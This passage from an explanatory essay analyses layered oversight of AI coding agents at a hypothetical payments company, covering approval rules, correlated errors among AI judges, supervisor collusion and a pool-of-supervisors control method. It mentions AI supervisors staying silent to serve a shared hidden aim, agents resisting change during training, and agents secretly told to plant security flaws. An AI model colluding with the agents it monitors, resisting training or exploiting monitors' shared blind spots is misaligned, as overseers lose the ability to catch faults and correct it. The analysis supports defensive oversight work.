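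| Three checkers, any one may approve | 99.9% | 48.8% |
| Three checkers, at least two must approve | 97.2% | 10.4% |

Requiring every approval (approval in series) stops more harm but blocks more good work. Accepting any approval (approval in parallel) does the opposite.

If 12 of the agents' 600 daily changes are bad, a single checker lets through two or three bad changes a day and blocks about 59 good ones. Requiring a second approval stops about two more bad changes a day and blocks about 53 more good ones. A third approval stops one more bad change every two or three days and blocks another 48 good ones a day.

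Series approval therefore suits actions that the company can't undo, such as sending customers' money abroad. Parallel approval suits experiments in a test environment, where a bad idea does little damage and rejecting a good one wastes it. A company can also end up with parallel approval by accident, if any of ten supervisors can grant a permission that another has refused. For 89 percent of bad requests, at least one of the ten would say yes.

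A committee that requires two approvals out of three wrongly approves fewer bad changes and wrongly rejects fewer good ones than a single checker, but every change must be read two or three times. *Committees, hierarchies and polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) works out how large each kind of organisation should be, and how much agreement a committee should require, when each evaluation has a cost.

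### When checkers share a blind spot

All these figures assume that checkers make mistakes independently. If three checkers each miss 20 percent of faults independently, all three miss the same fault 0.8 percent of the time. But suppose all three run on the same AI model, and half of each checker's misses come from something the model doesn't know, such as why a number used in encryption must change with every message. Then all three miss the same fault at least 10 percent of the time.

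Ten percent of faults then fall into the shared blind spot, and all three checkers miss them. Each checker also misses one in nine of the remaining faults, which brings its total to 20 percent. The chance that all three miss a fault is

0.1 + 0.9 × (1/9)³ = 0.101

or 10.1 percent, nearly 13 times the figure for independent checkers.

| Checkers | All miss the fault, if independent | All miss the fault, with the shared blind spot |
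|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 11.1% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 10.1% |
| 10 | under 0.001% | 10.0% |

The second checker still helps a good deal. The third adds little, and no number of further checkers gets the figure below 10 percent. To discover this, the company has to count how often the checkers miss the same fault. Testing them one at a time wouldn't reveal it, because each catches 80 percent of faults in either case.

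Checkers can also become less careful because they know others are checking. If two independent checkers each relax enough to miss 45 percent of faults, together they miss about 20 percent, which is no better than one careful checker who misses 20 percent.

### How alike AI models' mistakes are

AI models from different companies share many of their mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong answers. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company made more similar errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. One pair, from Google and Writer, gave the same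 wrong answer more than 99 percent of the time when both were wrong, although the researchers found no public link between the two models.

Shared errors affect how well one model can judge another. When both give the same wrong answer, the judge marks it as correct. Judges therefore overrated models less accurate than themselves. They also underrated more accurate ones, because a judge that gets a question wrong will mark the right answer as a mistake. A supervisor weaker than its agents could approve the faults it shares with them and reject good work that it doesn't understand.

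Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found that AI judges favoured models whose mistakes resembled their own. Their measure of similarity adjusts for accuracy, since two very accurate models will agree most of the time whatever their weaknesses. For example, a large model in Alibaba's Qwen family rated a small Qwen model's answers as 71 percent correct and those of a Llama model from Meta as 67 percent. On a multiple-choice version of the same test, the Llama model scored 51 percent and the small Qwen model 41 percent. The bias remained for all nine judges after the researchers controlled for accuracy. Across 130 models, more capable models also made more similar mistakes.

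Similarity also matters for the chain of increasingly capable overseers. When Goel and colleagues trained stronger models on weaker models' judgments, the stronger models improved more if the two had made different mistakes before training. The researchers acknowledge that these results are correlations from multiple-choice tests, so they don't prove that making a judge less similar would make it fairer.

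Newer models show the same pattern. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had AI judges choose the better of two responses. Their main group consisted of five small open models, each with two sets of instructions, making ten judges. The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.21, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that they always err together. The researchers convert this into an equivalent number of independent judges. For *n* judges with an average correlation of *ρ*, it is

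n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

which gives about 3.5 for these ten. If the correlation stayed the same, even a thousand judges would count as fewer than five.

Three much stronger judges, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, were right 91 to 93 percent of the time on one set of examples. Although they came from three different companies, the correlation between their errors was 0.56, so they counted as only 1.4 independent judges. For six strong judges, these three and three Gemini models, the correlation was 0.44. The checkers with the shared blind spot in the worked case also have a correlation of 0.44, so that example isn't extreme.

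Weaker judges can help if they make different mistakes. The errors of strong and weak judges had a correlation of only 0.07, and adding five weak judges to the six strong ones raised the equivalent number from 1.9 to 3.8. Majority-vote accuracy rose from 90.0 to 91.5 percent on one dataset and from 67.3 to 71.3 percent on another. On the first dataset, however, the three strongest judges alone reached 93.3 percent. Hossain and colleagues caution that the equivalent number measures lost information and doesn't predict how accurate a vote will be. The average correlation can also fall while majority decisions get worse, if the errors are concentrated in a small group of judges.

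A majority vote can miss the right answer even when one of the models gives it. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4 percent of questions. A majority vote was right 84.3 percent of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5 percent. A company could escalate every case in which one model disagrees, but someone would still have to work out whether that model was right.

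Adding a different kind of AI judge may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with "decision models", a separate type of scoring system. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors, even when run with more effort. Using the two kinds of judge in sequence brought only small gains. The study covered only two decision models, and some of these apparent errors may be cases on which the human raters disagreed.

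None of these studies tested supervisors reviewing agents' code. But they give the payments company little reason to assume that a second checker from another company would be independent of the first. A check that uses different evidence is more likely to be independent. For example, the company could try to restore an old backup instead of having five AI reviewers read the schedules for keys and backups.

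### When a supervisor gains by keeping quiet

A supervisor can also notice a fault and choose not to report it. In *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1985 working paper, journal version 1986), Tirole analysed a hierarchy in which an agent works for a principal and a supervisor reports on the agent. The principal can see what the agent produces, but this depends on both the agent's effort and how easy the job was. The supervisor sometimes finds proof of how easy it was, and can hide that proof but can't invent it.

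Suppose a job turns out to be easy. Without proof of this, the principal pays the usual price, which includes $100 for effort the agent didn't need to make. With proof, she would pay $100 less, so the agent would be willing to give the supervisor up to $100 to say nothing. If the job were hard, the agent would want the principal to see the proof. The agent and supervisor therefore gain from hiding evidence only when it would hurt the agent.

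The principal can prevent this by paying the supervisor at least as much for damaging evidence as the agent could offer for silence. If side payments lose half their value because they are risky or awkward to make, $50 is enough, and she keeps the other $50 that the evidence saves her. If side payments lose nothing, she must pay the full $100, and in this simplified example she gains nothing from having a supervisor. She could also reduce the agent's reward for results, which would leave less to gain from hiding evidence but give the agent less reason to work hard. Tirole concluded that such coalitions can considerably reduce supervision and communication in a hierarchy.

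Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, distinguish a supervisor who misreports what she found from one who agrees beforehand not to look. They conclude that the principal can ignore the second kind of collusion if supervision is likely to produce information at low cost. At the payments company, checking the mobile app's layout may be cheap, but checking the encryption is expensive.

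### Whether AI agents have bribes and contracts

Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, argue that principal-agent theory, a branch of economics, applies directly when a supervising agent hands out work to others. An agent has seen material that its supervisor hasn't, its aims are hard to read from its internal numbers, and its explanation may leave out much of the reasoning behind a decision. If it also has its own aims, the supervisor faces two classic problems. One is *hidden information*, such as what the agent is really like, which calls for better tests before the agent gets work. The other is *hidden action*, meaning what the agent does afterwards, which calls for monitoring or for rewards that depend on results.

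The researchers illustrate hidden action with a gold mine. The owner can't see how hard her miner works, but hard work raises the chance of a $2,000 find, instead of a $500 one, from one-third to two-thirds. A $100 bonus for the larger find gives the miner a reason to work hard and raises the owner's expected profit from $1,000 to about $1,433. The bonus works only if she can recognise the better result. A lead who rewards encryption agents for code that looks finished would be rewarding them without knowing whether the code was good.

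In *Monitoring Teams of AI Agents*, Ray (2025) models an AI supervisor that, like the agents it oversees, responds to incentives. The supervisor measures its team's output more accurately when it works harder, but effort reduces its own payoff, so the company has to motivate it as well as the agents. Ray proves that when conditions change, such as how uncertain the work is, the company should adjust the number of agents but not their rewards. He also finds that the best supervisors should oversee the best agents. The best agents in his model are the most productive ones, whereas a company worried about safety might prefer to put its best supervisor over the agents most likely to cause harm. The model assumes that agents within a team are identical, and Ray hasn't tested the results on real systems.

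AI agents generally don't earn wages, so the nearest counterpart to a contract is the score a developer uses in training. A developer could reward a supervising model for each real fault it finds and penalise it for each one it misses, much as Tirole's principal pays for damaging evidence. Training can also change what the agent wants, which a contract can't do. But AISI points out that an agent that knows it is in training may try to avoid being changed.

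AISI also identifies a gap in some of the standard theory, which holds that when a principal doesn't know everything an agent could do, the best contract can simply give the agent a fixed share of the results. That conclusion assumes that none of the agent's possible actions could severely harm the principal, but an agent with access to customers' money may well be able to cause such harm.

Bribery has a less exact counterpart among AI systems. Two systems might trade favours, but they might not need to. If a supervisor and an agent run on the same model and training has given both the same unwanted aim, the supervisor can serve that aim by staying silent. Making payments difficult wouldn't prevent this, because no payment is involved. The bias that Goel and colleagues measured can also make a supervisor lenient towards similar agents without any shared aim or agreement. A company that sees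 a supervisor approve bad work may not be able to tell which of these was the cause. AISI lists preventing collusion between agents and their monitors as an open problem, along with defining what would make models "independent".

### Who checks the last checker

If every supervisor needs a supervisor, the hierarchy never ends. In a finance term paper, Xiong added a supervisor of the supervisor to Tirole's model and found that adding a further level was never efficient. This is a student's result about workers who respond to payments, so it is weak evidence for stopping AI supervision at any particular level. A company still has to decide what to rely on at the top of the hierarchy, and researchers have suggested several answers.

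One layer is a person, the lead, but having the final authority doesn't give her the knowledge to use it. Mitchell and colleagues argue that she also has to be able to see independently what is happening, and she mostly can't. *The Oversight Game* (2025) shows another limit. At each step in its model, the agent either acts or asks, while the person either trusts it or oversees it. Her oversight takes effect only if the agent asks, so she can't override an agent that acts on its own. An agent that doesn't detect that it needs help would act without asking, as with the silent errors in a hierarchy of specialists.

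Supervisors could also check one another. The encryption and database supervisors could review each other's work, but each may not know the other's field. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) offers a way to combine the judgments of experts who each know only part of a subject. An expert who can't say which answer is right may still be able to say that a particular answer is wrong. In the simplest case, each question has ten possible answers, and an expert rules out one wrong answer picked at random. When an AI answers wrongly, it will choose the ruled-out answer one time in nine, so if it does this on 2 percent of all questions, it must be wrong on about 18 percent. This measures the AI's overall accuracy, but it doesn't show which of the answers that experts didn't rule out are wrong.

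A company can also audit its supervisors with planted faults, though whoever chooses the faults then becomes the last overseer in the chain. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to estimate how accurate the judges are and which mistakes they share. If two supervisors each miss 20 of 100 planted faults, they should both miss about four of them by chance. If they both miss 11, they probably share a blind spot.

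### Pools of supervisors

William Overman and Mohsen Bayati propose a pool of weak supervisors in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*. The agent suggests several possible actions, one of which must be a safe fallback, such as doing nothing or asking for help. Every supervisor scores each action. The penalty for an action is the total amount by which the supervisors' scores for it differ from their scores for the fallback. The system then picks the action with the highest value of

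usefulness − w × penalty

where *w* sets how cautious the system is. The supervisors don't have to agree on what the agent should do.

After each action, the system finds out whether it caused harm and adjusts its caution:

new w = old w + step × (harm − target)

Harm is 1 if something went wrong and 0 if nothing did, and the target is the share of harmful actions that the company will accept. With a target of 5 percent and a step of 0.3, one harmful action raises *w* by 0.285 and each harmless one lowers it by 0.015. So 19 harmless actions are needed to undo the extra caution from a single harmful action.

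Overman and Bayati prove that after *T* actions, the average harm is at most the target plus *K*/*T*. *K* depends on the step size and on how far the starting caution is below the level at which the system would always choose the fallback. If *K* is 11, the average could exceed the target by up to 3.7 percentage points after 300 actions, but by less than 0.4 points after 3,000. The bound holds even if an adversary chooses the situations the system faces.

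The proof requires a fallback that never does harm and reliable information about harm after each action. That information can arrive after a limited delay and contain random errors. The supervisors must also score every other action at least slightly differently from the fallback. If they all share a blind spot and give a dangerous action exactly the same scores as the fallback, the penalty is zero and more caution will not stop the action.

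Overman and Bayati tested the method on 300 real software problems. For each, a Claude Sonnet 4.6 agent wrote a thorough fix, a medium one, and a minimal one that served as the fallback. In about half the cases, the agent had secret instructions to put a security flaw in the thorough fix. Ten supervisors running on a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, each saw the proposed fix and four random files.

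| Rule for choosing a fix | Chosen fixes with a planted flaw | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always the fallback | 0% | 12.0% |
| Pool with a 1% target | 1.3% | 13.0% |
| Pool with a 5% target | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Pool with a 10% target | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| Always the thorough fix | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The pool stayed close to its targets but lost most of the agent's usefulness. At the 5 percent target, it solved only 2.3 percentage points more problems than the fallback, out of a possible gain of 17 points.

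The number of supervisors in the pool made surprisingly little difference. In a version with GPT-5.4 models and a 5 percent target, one supervisor kept the rate of flawed fixes to 7.1 percent and ten kept it to 4.7 percent. Most of the control comes from learning afterwards whether each fix was flawed. The researchers knew because they had planted the flaws, but the payments company might not learn about a reused encryption number for months. If it used another AI judge to decide whether harm had occurred, it would need someone to check that judge.

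Overman and Bayati also say that the method isn't well suited to very rare catastrophes. It controls an average, so at the payments company a 5 percent target would permit 30 harmful changes a day. The company could use it for small faults that are found quickly, but not for leaks of every customer's data, which would be unacceptable even once.

### When another layer is worth it

Sah and Stiglitz weigh the gain from evaluating projects further against the cost of doing so. For the payments company, this leads to a simple rule. Of the changes that the existing layers approve, let *p* be the share that are bad. Let *k* be the share of those bad changes that the new layer would catch, and *H* the harm that each would do. Let *f* be the share of good changes that the new layer would wrongly block, *B* the cost of blocking one, and *C* the cost of each check, including the delay. The extra layer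 is worth adding if

p × k × H > (1 − p) × f × B + C

The value of *k* is easy to get wrong because a checker may catch 80 percent of all faults but far fewer of those that earlier checkers missed. In the blind-spot example, the second checker catches 44 percent of the faults that the first one missed, and the third catches only 9 percent of what then remains. The company can measure this by giving the new checker only the planted faults that got past the existing checkers.

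Suppose that each check costs $20 including delay, that blocking a good change costs $100, and that the 600 daily changes again include 12 bad ones. The table shows how much harm a bad change must do, on average, for each additional layer to pay for itself:

| Added layer | Harm needed if mistakes are independent | Harm needed with the shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Second | $8,300 | $14,900 |
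| Third | $37,200 | $120,800 |

A second checker may be worthwhile for most changes to the payment system, but a third that shares the others' blind spot is worthwhile only where the typical bad change would be very expensive. The company should therefore apply the rule separately to each kind of work, since a fault in the app's layout might cost $500 and one in the encryption might cost millions.

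Delay can matter more than the work of checking. If each check takes half an hour, three in a row hold up an urgent security repair for an hour and a half. The company could cut the delay to half an hour, and still require every approval, by having all three checkers read the change at once. But they would then all have to read changes that one checker would otherwise have rejected before the others saw them.

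The company should also compare adding another layer with other ways to spend the same money. A program that rejects any encryption routine that uses the same number twice would cost almost nothing to run and would rarely block good work. It would catch only that kind of fault, but every AI reviewer in the stack might miss such a fault.
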